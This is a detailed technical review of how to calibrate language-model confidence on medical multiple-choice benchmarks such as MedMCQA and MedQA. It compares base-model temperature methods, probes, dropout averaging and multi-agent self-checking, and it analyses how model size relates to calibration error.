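2. Compute the same ratio for two or four other base models of similar size, and average the results to get c.
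3. Set the weight w to u × c. Questions on which the post-trained model agrees with its own base model keep a weight of 1.

The other base models guard against a high u that only reflects a base model with nearly equal probabilities for all options. The temperature then minimizes the weighted average divergence from the post-trained model's own base model:

[sum over questions of w × KL] / [sum over questions of w]

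In the third row of the example, the base model gives the selected option a probability of 0.10 and its most probable option 0.60, so u is 0.17. If two other base models have ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, c is 0.6 and the weight is 0.10. Fitting this question and the one in the first row together gives the following results.

| Treatment of the disagreement | Weight | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
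| Left out, as in DACA | 0 | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| SupportCal weight | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Full weight | 1 | 10 | 0.35 |

SupportCal picks the other base models by their average support for the post-trained model's answers on the disagreements. These extra models are meant to solve the problem of uninformative models, but the rule can favour such models because a model that gives every option nearly the same probability has a ratio close to 1 on every question.

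#### When the best temperature is finite

*SupportCal* also gives the exact condition for a finite temperature. For each question, define the margin as

m = [sum over k of p(k) × z(k)] − [plain average of the logits]

The best temperature is finite if and only if the weighted average of the margins is positive. The proof uses the fact that the weighted divergence is a convex function of 1/T, because its second derivative is a weighted average of the variances of the logits. Its slope at 1/T = 0, where all options are equally probable, is minus the weighted average margin.

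If the average margin is positive, the divergence falls at first as 1/T increases from 0. It must rise later, because as 1/T grows the post-trained model puts all its probability on the option with the highest logit, and the base model's average logit is always lower than the highest logit. The divergence is therefore lowest at a finite temperature. If the average margin is zero or negative, the divergence only rises as 1/T increases from 0, so the best temperature is infinite.

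The three rows of the example have margins of 1.80, 0.25 and −0.70. The weights make a positive average more likely but don't guarantee it. Among the MedMCQA disagreements, the mean weight was 0.24 for questions with a negative margin and 0.37 for those with a positive margin.

#### Results on MedMCQA

The main test used 12 post-trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 families. For each of five random seeds, the researchers fitted the temperature on 30% of the questions and measured ECE on the other 70%, with ten equal-width bins.

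| Method | Average ECE, in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 31.9 |
| Stated confidence, one reply | 38.3 |
| Stated confidence, five replies combined | 29.7 |
| Averaging over option orders | 18.0 |
| DACA | 6.7 |
| SupportCal, two other base models | 5.1 |
| SupportCal, four other base models | 5.1 |

SupportCal had a lower mean ECE than DACA for all 12 models. The median improvement was only about one point, and three models accounted for more than 60% of the total improvement. Most of the benefit comes from using a base model at all.

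The study doesn't include temperature scaling with labels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 5.1 points a better temperature could remove. It also doesn't test one fixed weight for all disagreements. Putting back about half of them at full weight helped, so a fixed weight of 0.5 might achieve much of the improvement without any extra models.

Using the base model's support without the other models can worsen calibration. In one of the two MedMCQA cases that the researchers chose to illustrate this, Yi-1.5 9B had an ECE of 2.7 points with DACA, 3.8 with weights based on u alone and 2.3 with the full method.

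### A low ECE with a high MCE

DACA's results on MedMCQA include a striking difference between the two measures. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after DACA | MCE before | MCE after DACA | MCE after labelled scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 19.8 | 3.5 | 22.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 21.8 | 3.9 | 26.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 26.6 | 1.7 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 11.5 |

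DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the lowest corrected ECE of the three models, at 1.7 points. If Luo and colleagues used the standard 4,183 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would get about the same ECE on the test part by chance. But in one bin, confidence and accuracy still differ by about 33 points. That bin can hold at most about 5% of the answers, because a larger share would push the ECE above 1.7 points.

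Labelled temperature scaling gave almost the same ECE, 1.8 points, but a much lower MCE. A user who looked only at ECE would consider the two corrections equivalent. Luo and colleagues don't report where the bin with the largest error lies or how many answers it contains. The MCE varied by only about two points between splits, which would be surprising if that bin held very few answers.

The other two models' corrected MCEs are exactly 10.000 with no spread, as are several others in the study, including the Llama 3.1 8B values mentioned earlier. Luo and colleagues don't explain this, but the software probably has a minimum of 10, because none of their MCEs on MedMCQA or on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, is lower.

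The spreads support that explanation. Nine entries are slightly above 10 and have a spread twice the excess, such as 10.142 ± 0.284. Five runs produce this pattern when four return exactly 10 and one returns more.

One possible cause is the empty bin between 0.1 and 0.2. A program that gave this bin an accuracy of 0 and a confidence of 0.1, its lower edge, would always calculate a gap of ten points there. Whatever the cause, an MCE of 10.000 in these results is best read as "10 or less", so if two corrections both have this value, we can't tell which has the smaller worst gap.

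### Reading confidence from the base model directly

DACA and SupportCal use the base model only to fit a temperature, whereas BaseCal runs it on every new answer. After the post-trained model answers, the base model processes the same question and answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. For a one-letter answer, this is the base model's probability for that letter. In the third row of the earlier example, the confidence would be 0.10, whereas a temperature cannot lower it below 0.25.

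Because the correction differs from question to question, it can also change which answers rank as most reliable. It requires a second model run for every answer. A version that needs less computation learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer to the result. Fitting the map requires questions but no answer key.

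Tan and colleagues compared both versions with DACA on MMLU. The figures are ECEs in percentage points.

| Post-trained model | No correction | DACA | BaseCal, second run | BaseCal, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 24.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The second run beat DACA on all three models, though the difference was clear only on Qwen2.5. The linear map performed about as well as DACA. Neither version has results on a medical question set.

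### When the base model is a poor reference

All these methods assume that the base model is well calibrated on the questions being asked, which nobody can confirm without knowing some of the correct answers. A hundred labelled questions would be enough for a rough check, but also enough to fit a rough temperature directly. Label-free correction is therefore most useful when labels are very scarce, or when many subjects each need their own temperature.

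The assumption failed on some of the open-ended questions that Tan and colleagues tested. On three of their four sets, running the base model on each answer still left an ECE of 16 to 32 points, compared with 5 to 13 for temperature scaling with labels. The method roughly halved the original error, but the base models' probabilities were also much too high for these answers.

The prompt can also make the base model's probabilities a poor reference. Müller and colleagues found that base models often put little of their probability on the answer letters, so anyone using these methods on exam questions should first check how much the base model puts there.

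Developers of closed models usually don't release the base version. Luo and colleagues tried base models from other families as substitutes on MedMCQA. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2 points to 8.0 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, 7.8 with Qwen2.5 7B and 7.0 with Gemma 3 12B. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 20.5 to about 7 with each of the three. These errors are about twice those of the two large models that had their own base models as references. A small base model is much less accurate than GPT-4o, so its confidence probably understates how often the answers they agree on are right.

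Long written reasoning causes the most serious failure so far. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested five Qwen3 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on open-ended questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The base version of each model scored the reasoning model's output with or without the reasoning. The table gives the range over the five models. Calibration error is the root-mean-square version of ECE, which gives large gaps more weight.

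| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, answer without the reasoning | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Base model, answer with the reasoning | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Agreement among 100 sampled answers | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

The base models' probabilities were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones without the reasoning, and worse than chance with it. When the reasoning was included, the base models tended to give wrong responses a higher probability than right ones. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike the text that base models learned from, and that the reasoning models are now far more capable than their base versions.

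Multiple-choice exams might be less affected, because a base model can give probabilities for the letters without processing any reasoning. But if a reasoning model answers many questions that its base model can't, the two will agree less often, and the base model's confidence will be of little use on the questions where they disagree. Agreement among repeated answers needs neither a base model nor an answer key, and it was the better guide in almost every comparison. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the base model's scores with the reasoning included had a lower calibration error (0.14 against 0.20), but they still ranked answers worse than chance.

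## Calibrators that use the model's internal states or repeated runs

Temperature scaling uses only the option logits, so it gives the same confidence to any two questions with the same logits. Other calibration modules also use the model's internal states (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) or several runs on the same question. This extra information can help separate right answers from wrong ones. But in medical studies so far, the main benefit of these modules has been lower ECE, and a single temperature achieves much of that reduction.

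| Module | Input | What developers train | Output | Extra cost per question | Can it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted temperature | Internal states on unlabelled questions | A small network | One temperature for the task | Under 1% more time | No |
| Correctness classifier | Internal state after an answer | A small network or adapter | Probability that the answer is right | At most about one extra run | No |
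| Averaging over dropout or adapters | The question | Nothing for dropout, or several adapters | Averaged option probabilities | One run per sample | Yes |
| Self-checking by several instances | The question and the model's own reasoning | Nothing | An answer and a confidence | 15 extra calls in one system | Yes |

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

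### Predicting a temperature for a new task

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict the best temperature for a task that has no labelled questions.

1. Run the language model on labelled questions from many other tasks and save its final internal state for each.
2. Train the network to turn each state into a positive number. The average over a task's questions is the task's temperature, and training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers at that temperature.
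3. For a new task, apply the network to the unlabelled questions and average its outputs.

They tested this with Llama-2-Chat 7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU, training on 56 subjects and testing on the remaining one each time. The table shows averages over subjects.

| Correction | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.482 |
| Averaging over option orders | 0.196 | 0.431 |
| One temperature fitted to the other subjects | 0.119 | 0.344 |
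| Predicted temperature | 0.078 | 0.304 |
| Temperature fitted to the test subject's own labels | 0.062 | 0.298 |

The last row is a best case because it uses the test answers. On tests of about 250 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.06, so the predicted temperature left little error to remove. The high MCEs in the last two rows probably come from bins with very few answers.

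The predicted temperature was better than ordinary temperature scaling when fewer than about 30 labelled questions from the new subject were available to fit the latter, and worse when there were more. The method needs a varied collection of labelled tasks, and its results improved sharply when the number of training tasks rose from five to ten. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection, its advantage over a single temperature from the other tasks was within the margin of error.

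*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reused the predicted temperature in models that improve by revising their own answers. The methods in the previous section that fit a temperature to the base model have the same aim but need no labelled tasks.

*TTCL* (2026) trains on the new, unlabelled questions themselves, using several of the model's own responses to each question in place of an answer key. On eight mathematics and factual benchmarks, it reduced the ECE of base models by an average of 71% and raised their accuracy by 40%, both in relative terms. Part of the reduction in ECE comes from the higher accuracy, because an overconfident model that gets more answers right has a smaller gap between its confidence and its accuracy. It has no medical results yet.

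### Classifiers trained to predict correctness

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of a method known as calibration-tuning, which trains a correctness classifier to estimate whether a given answer is right. The first is a probe that reads the frozen model's last layer. The second adds a LoRA adapter, so training can also change the internal states. The third also uses an adapter, but asks the model in words whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of "yes" as its estimate.

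They trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 general datasets and held back 2,000 more to fit a temperature. The models were Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and their instruction-tuned versions. Each training run took one to three GPU-days. The original model still gives the answers, so its accuracy doesn't change.

On multiple-choice MMLU, even the probe had better ECE and AUROC than the standard baselines, including the highest option probability. On open-ended questions, good results required an adapter, and about 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000.

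The same training can affect calibration and discrimination differently. When Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions, average ECE fell from 29.9% to 10.8%, but AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. On 62 programming problems, a task type absent from the training data, the adapter raised Llama 2 7B's AUROC from 56.9% to 80.0%, but ECE worsened from 41.0% to 46.4%. The classifier ranked answers usefully on the new task, but its probabilities needed to be recalibrated.

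These classifiers partly learn which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original right-or-wrong labels, so the resulting classifier could learn only from the questions. It did about as well as a probe but clearly worse than a classifier trained on the real answers, so the answers matter too. A classifier that relies on topic would help find a model's weak specialties but would be less useful for choosing between two cardiology answers.

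Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, test how easily a model's answer changes when its final internal state is altered. They move the state in five steps of increasing size, in the direction that most quickly lowers the probability of the chosen token. A classifier then estimates confidence from the effects, such as how far the state had to move before another token became the most probable.

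In four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced ECE by about 55% and raised AUROC by six points on versions of MMLU, compared with the strongest of the earlier methods, which included temperature scaling and calibration-tuning. The paper also reports a five-point gain in accuracy, but this must refer to the classifier's right-or-wrong verdicts, because the language model is frozen.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) trains an adapter to state a probe's estimate as a confidence from 5% to 95%, in steps of 10 points. This is convenient for users, but the stated confidence can't exceed 95%, even for an answer that is 99% certain. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's Brier score fell from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. The study describes this as better calibration, although Brier scores also tend to improve when a model becomes more accurate.

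The medical evidence is less encouraging. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested simple probes on four models with two to eight billion parameters. Most probes remained poorly calibrated even after Platt scaling.

### Averaging over dropout or adapters

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. If it stays on when the network answers, each run uses a slightly different network and gives different option probabilities. Averaging M runs gives

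p(k) = [p₁(k) + p₂(k) + … + p_M(k)] / M

When the top option differs between runs, the averaged distribution is flatter than that of a typical single run. Two questions with the same original logits can therefore get different confidence, and the selected option can change. Suppose A gets probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 in three runs, and B gets 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90. A has the higher probability in two of the runs, but B has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.38.

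Monte Carlo dropout works only if the network includes dropout layers. Shen and colleagues found that enabling dropout in Llama-2-Chat 7B produced no variation between runs.

Adapter weights can also vary between runs. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) trains several adapters for the same model and averages their predictions, which improved accuracy and calibration over a single fine-tuned model on six datasets. A Bayesian variant fits a probability distribution over the weights of one adapter and draws several sets of weights from it. Both methods require a separate run on every question for each set of weights.

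### MedBayes-Lite

*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the most detailed medical test of dropout averaging. The test used biomedical encoder models, which classify text rather than generate it and have roughly 100 million parameters, far fewer than current language models.

The module averages 15 runs with a dropout rate of 0.2, applies a temperature fitted to held-out questions, and withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Its confidence score is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. The table shows results for PubMedBERT on 3,683 MedMCQA questions. Coverage is the share of questions answered at a threshold of 0.7.

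| Version | ECE | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Area under risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.255 | 0.541 | 0.571 | 0.376 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.081 | 0.217 | 0.721 | 0.375 |
| Dropout averaging | 0.087 | 0.200 | 0.723 | 0.392 |
| Full module | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.818 | 0.392 |

On a test of this size, a perfectly calibrated model would by chance have about the same ECE as the full module. Temperature scaling alone accounted for three quarters of the reduction in ECE. Hossain and colleagues didn't test Platt scaling, whose second parameter might have removed some of the remaining error without extra runs of the model.

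The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted answers as the model answers more questions, starting with its most confident answers. A smaller area under the curve is better, and the area depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. The full module ranked answers no better than the uncorrected model did.

The rise in the accuracy of accepted answers, from 57% to 82%, therefore comes from answering fewer questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the uncorrected model would answer 541 and get 232 wrong. The full module would answer 100 and get 18 wrong, but it would withhold 227 correct answers that the uncorrected model would give. Because the two risk-coverage curves almost coincide, the uncorrected model could achieve nearly the same result with a higher threshold. The module's advantage is that its threshold is a roughly accurate guide to how likely an answer is to be correct.

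Changing the dropout rate had an effect much like changing the temperature. In a separate test without the temperature step, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered ECE from 0.156 to 0.010. But it also lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 33.3%, and at the higher rate no answer passed the threshold.

On 350 PubMedQA questions, four encoders were already fairly well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.060 to 0.075, and the module didn't improve them overall. Ensembles of separately trained networks ranked answers better than single networks, with lower areas (0.345 to 0.363, against 0.371 to 0.394), but a five-network ensemble needed five times as many parameters as a single network.

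Dropout averaging also failed to detect implausible numbers. Changing a numeric value in the question left mean confidence almost the same, while adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by 0.051. This is a serious weakness for questions about doses or laboratory results.

#### Trained on MedMCQA, tested on MedQA

Hossain and colleagues also applied the models tuned on MedMCQA to 973 MedQA questions. The full module's ECEs below come from a separate run and differ slightly from the one above.

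| Model and version | ECE, MedMCQA | ECE, MedQA | Coverage, MedQA | Accuracy of accepted answers, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, uncorrected | 0.255 | 0.325 | 0.541 | 0.437 |
| PubMedBERT, full module | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.539 |
| BioBERT, uncorrected | 0.317 | 0.410 | 0.486 | 0.288 |
| BioBERT, full module | 0.015 | 0.084 | 0.002 | 0.143 |

The corrected models remained much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones, although ECE nearly doubled for PubMedBERT and rose more than fivefold for BioBERT. Hossain and colleagues emphasize the drop in wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 on high-severity questions, which they identified using keyword rules. The uncorrected models made such errors on about 21% of these questions; with the full module, they made almost none.

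It achieved this by answering very few questions. At a threshold of 0.7, PubMedBERT answered about 25 of the 973 and BioBERT about two. Only 54% of PubMedBERT's accepted answers were right, so it was probably still overconfident at the top of its confidence range. Such overconfidence has little effect on ECE because it involves so few answers.

With temperature scaling alone, PubMedBERT's ECE on MedQA was higher, at 0.094. But the model answered four times as many questions as with the full module, got 58% of them right, and had a severe-error rate of 1.5%. Temperature scaling alone was at least as good for a user who needs some answers.

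### Four specialists that check themselves

Repeated runs can also check an answer's reasoning. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* described a system of four instances of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to act as specialists in respiratory medicine, cardiology, neurology and gastroenterology.

1. Each specialist answers the question, explains its reasoning and states a confidence.
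2. It writes four questions about factual claims in its explanation.
3. It answers these questions twice, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The system compares each pair of answers by the words they share, and multiplies the stated confidence by the share of pairs that agree.
5. The option with the highest total score wins.

If all four specialists agree, the system reports the highest of their scores. Otherwise it combines the mean and the lowest score of the winning side, giving the mean a weight equal to that side's share of the votes. Suppose three specialists choose C with scores of 0.90, 0.675 and 0.45, and one chooses B with 0.90. C wins, with a confidence of 0.75 × 0.675 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.62.

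The table shows the results on 250 MedQA questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.899 | 0.355 | 0.574 | 116 |
| One specialist with checks | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 | 207 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.587 | 464 |
| Four specialists with checks | 59.2% | 0.569 | 0.091 | 0.630 | 833 |

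The full system reduced ECE by 74%, and most of the reduction came from the checks. The checks seem to work mainly by lowering confidence. With one specialist, they lowered it too far, turning overconfidence of 0.355 into underconfidence of about 0.12. The improvement in AUROC is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the first and last rows overlap (0.533 to 0.616 and 0.561 to 0.699).

The researcher built the test mainly from questions on which at least two specialists gave different answers, so the 74% figure is a poor guide to ordinary exams. Models are less accurate on such questions but state nearly the same confidence, which raises the starting ECE and leaves more error to remove. In Hossain and colleagues' sample of 200 ordinary MedQA questions, the same model got 69% right and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.167, less than half the single specialist's 0.355. The prompts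 also differed, so question selection may not explain the whole difference.

On easier questions, the checks could make calibration worse. A model that answers with a confidence of 0.90 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10. If the checks lowered its confidence to 0.60, its ECE would rise to 0.20. Reporting the highest score when all specialists agree limits this risk, but the study didn't test it on a full exam.

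The study also left out temperature scaling because it needs labels. A single specialist's confidence averaged 0.90 but its accuracy was 54%, so even a small labelled sample would have been enough to estimate most of the necessary correction.

The study also did not test whether 16 ordinary runs would do as well as its 16 calls per question. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that simple agreement between runs might not do as well. On their 200 MedMCQA questions, agreement between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's sampled answers had an ECE of 0.484, compared with 0.355 for its stated confidence, because the samples often agreed on a wrong answer. On 250 MedMCQA questions chosen for disagreement, the four-specialist system had an ECE of 0.176. But adding the checks to the four specialists lowered accuracy on those questions from 46.8% to 44.0%, because a wrong answer can come with perfectly consistent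 reasoning.

### Lowering confidence for atypical cases

An earlier medical method replaces repeated runs with one extra judgement. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, asked four commercial models to rate how typical each case was, from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical), along with an answer and a stated confidence. The corrected confidence is

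corrected confidence = stated confidence × exp(typicality − 1)

A confidence of 0.90 stays the same for a fully typical case and falls to 0.55 for a case with a typicality rating of 0.5. In another version, the model rates each symptom separately and the exponential factors are averaged. Neither version needs training or labels, but asking for the ratings can slightly change the model's answers.

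Rating the whole case reduced ECE for every model on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. On MedQA, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.084 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.133 to 0.085 for GPT-4 Turbo. But AUROC also fell in nine of the 12 comparisons with plain stated confidence. For GPT-3.5 on MedQA, it dropped from 0.553 to 0.530.

The formula can only lower confidence, so it tends to help an overconfident model even if the typicality ratings contain no useful information. Qin and colleagues found no consistent relation between GPT-3.5's ratings and its accuracy. The method therefore seems to have worked mostly by lowering confidence overall, and it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

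### When a module beats one temperature

A predicted temperature is worth trying when a new subject has fewer than about 30 labelled questions but many related subjects have answer keys. With a hundred or more labelled questions, temperature or Platt scaling is the better starting point. These corrections also combine well with the larger modules, since both calibration-tuning and MedBayes-Lite include a fitted temperature.

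The stronger reason to use a larger module is that it may better separate correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination). The evidence for this is strongest for classifiers trained on internal states, followed by ensembles of separately trained networks, though most of it comes from general questions. Dropout averaging and typicality ratings mainly changed the confidence scale. A study can distinguish better discrimination from a change of scale by fitting a temperature to the same labelled questions and comparing the methods at equal coverage rather than at the same threshold.

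A classifier can use the internal states of a different model from the one that gave the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better at predicting which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right than Llama 2 7B itself was. A hospital could therefore train an open model on about 1,000 graded answers from a closed model and use it to rank the closed model's new answers by how likely they are to be right, although nobody has yet shown that this works on medical exams.

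## Comparing model sizes before and after correction

Within a family of post-trained models, larger models usually have a lower ECE on MedMCQA before correction. This seems to be mostly because they are more accurate, since small and large models are often about equally confident. After a fitted temperature lowers the models' confidence, their size does not predict their calibration error well.

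### Making a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses models from one family and the same questions, prompt, scoring method and bins. It also reports accuracy and mean confidence alongside ECE, because a change in either can lower ECE.

Numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each model weight, also has to match. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested models at three levels of precision on questions about patient records. The table shows the accuracy of the models' written answers.

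| Precision | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79.9% | 95.3% |
| 8-bit | 79.3% | 65.1% |
| 4-bit | 72.6% | 92.1% |

With 8-bit weights, the smaller model looks better. Someone who compressed only the 70B model to fit their hardware could mistake this for an effect of size.

Differences between studies can be as large as differences between model sizes. On MedMCQA, Qwen2.5-7B had an uncorrected ECE of 32.4 points in *SupportCal* and 38.6 in Mariya's experiments, which used 4-bit weights and only the questions marked as having a single correct choice. That gap of about six points is larger than the one between the 7B and 14B models in *SupportCal*.

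### MedMCQA results from 4 to 34 billion parameters

*SupportCal* gives the best comparison on medical questions because it tests three model families at three sizes each under one protocol. The table shows ECE in percentage points. CAPE averages over option orders. DACA and SupportCal (here with two other base models) fit a temperature to the base model's probabilities.

| Model | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
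|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4 | 28.6 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.0 | 21.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.1 | 13.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 22.8 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.6 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 38.3 | 24.6 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 33.7 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 24.9 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 10.3 |

Before correction, ECE falls with every step up in size, by a total of 20 points in Gemma 3, 12 in Qwen2.5 and 13 in Yi-1.5. But a larger model doesn't always have a lower ECE than a smaller one from another family. *SupportCal* tested Llama 3 only at 8B, and its uncorrected ECE was 23.1 points, lower than that of Gemma 3 27B or Yi-1.5 34B. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as Llama 3 8B, had 37.2.

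CAPE preserves the order of model sizes in all three families. It removes a larger share of the error from the larger models, for example 54% for Gemma 3 27B compared with 43% for Gemma 3 4B.

The two temperature methods shrink the differences much more. With SupportCal, the Gemma 3 models are within 1.6 points of each other, and the smallest has the lowest error. The Qwen2.5 models keep their order, but the gap between the 7B and 32B models falls from 11.8 points to 2.6. With DACA, both families keep their order, with gaps of 5.3 and 2.9 points. Some of these differences are hard to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have an ECE of about two points on this test by chance.

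Yi-1.5 is the exception: after correction, the 9B model's ECE is about eight points lower than that of either other model. The base models that supplied the temperatures are probably the cause, rather than the post-trained 6B and 34B models. When Luo and colleagues fitted temperatures using correct answers on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the three Yi-1.5 models had almost the same ECE. The figures are ECEs in points, averaged over the subjects.

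| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 6B | 24.7 | 9.0 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9 | 8.4 |

The two Llama 3 models differ almost ninefold in size. Their calibration errors were five points apart before correction and less than 0.1 points apart after it, which is the clearest evidence that one temperature can remove the size effect. However, each subject has few test questions, so much of the remaining error is due to chance and could hide a small real difference between the models.

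### Models of 70 billion parameters and more

Luo and colleagues also tested larger models on MedMCQA, again with ten bins. The table shows ECE in points. The test had no public base version of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, so their DACA figures use Gemma 3 12B as the reference.

| Model | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 19.8 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.8 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
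| GPT-4o | 21.2 | Not reported | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.5 | Not reported | 6.7 |

These results and the *SupportCal* table come from separate runs, so small differences between them mean little. For Gemma 3 27B, Luo and colleagues measured an uncorrected ECE of 28.9 points, and *SupportCal* reported 30.1.

Luo and colleagues write that uncorrected ECE falls steadily as models grow. The *SupportCal* results show the same trend up to about 30 billion parameters, but the improvement seems to level off beyond that. Qwen2.5 has an ECE of 20.6 points at 32B and 21.8 at 72B, a difference no larger than the one between the two studies' figures for Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3's ECE falls by only about three points between 8B and 70B.

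The larger models remain more useful after correction because temperature scaling does not change any answers, so they keep their higher accuracy. After DACA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model, had a lower ECE than Llama 3 70B, 1.7 points against 3.5. But Llama 3 70B had the better (lower) Brier score for the selected option, 0.163 against 0.229.

### How much of the size effect is accuracy

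If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. For two such models, therefore,

change in ECE = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose three models all have a mean confidence of 0.95 and accuracies of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Their ECEs are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. The most accurate model looks far better calibrated, although its mean confidence is no lower than the others'. Fitting a temperature separately to each model would bring its mean confidence close to its accuracy and remove most of the differences in ECE.

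*SupportCal* doesn't report accuracies, but other studies do for the Qwen2.5 models. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) gives a MedMCQA accuracy of 54.4% for the 7B model. *ReasonMed* (2025) gives 63.4% for the 14B model and 67.6% for the 32B model. If a model were overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy plus its ECE.

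| Qwen2.5 model | Published accuracy | ECE in *SupportCal* | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 54.4% | 32.4 | 86.8% |
| 14B | 63.4% | 27.3 | 90.7% |
| 32B | 67.6% | 20.6 | 88.2% |

From 7B to 32B, accuracy rises by 13.2 points and ECE falls by 11.8. Implied confidence rises by 1.4 points, so the gain in accuracy is enough to explain the whole drop in ECE. The two changes match less closely in the individual steps. Between 7B and 14B, for example, accuracy rises by 9.0 points but ECE falls by only 5.1.

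This test is rough because the accuracies come from other prompts and possibly other versions of the models. Using Mariya's accuracy of 56.1% for the 7B model would raise its implied confidence to 88.5%, which hardly changes the result. But Mariya also ran that model in 4-bit precision and directly measured a mean confidence of 94.8%.

Combining studies can also give impossible results. Boie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 85.7% for GPT-4o on MedMCQA, and adding the ECE of 21.2 points from Luo and colleagues gives a mean confidence of 106.9%. This is probably because GPT-4o explained its answers in Boie and colleagues' test, whereas Luo and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter. GPT-4o was probably less accurate when it had to answer immediately.

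The figures for Gemma 3 fit the same explanation, but a change in confidence could account for more of the difference. If the 4B model was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 50.4 points means that its accuracy was at most 49.6%. The same reasoning gives a limit of 69.9% for the 27B model. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists MedMCQA accuracies of 55.7% and 70.2% for the original medical versions of these models, a difference of 14.5 points. If the general versions differ by about as much, accuracy accounts for roughly 70% of the 20-point fall in ECE.

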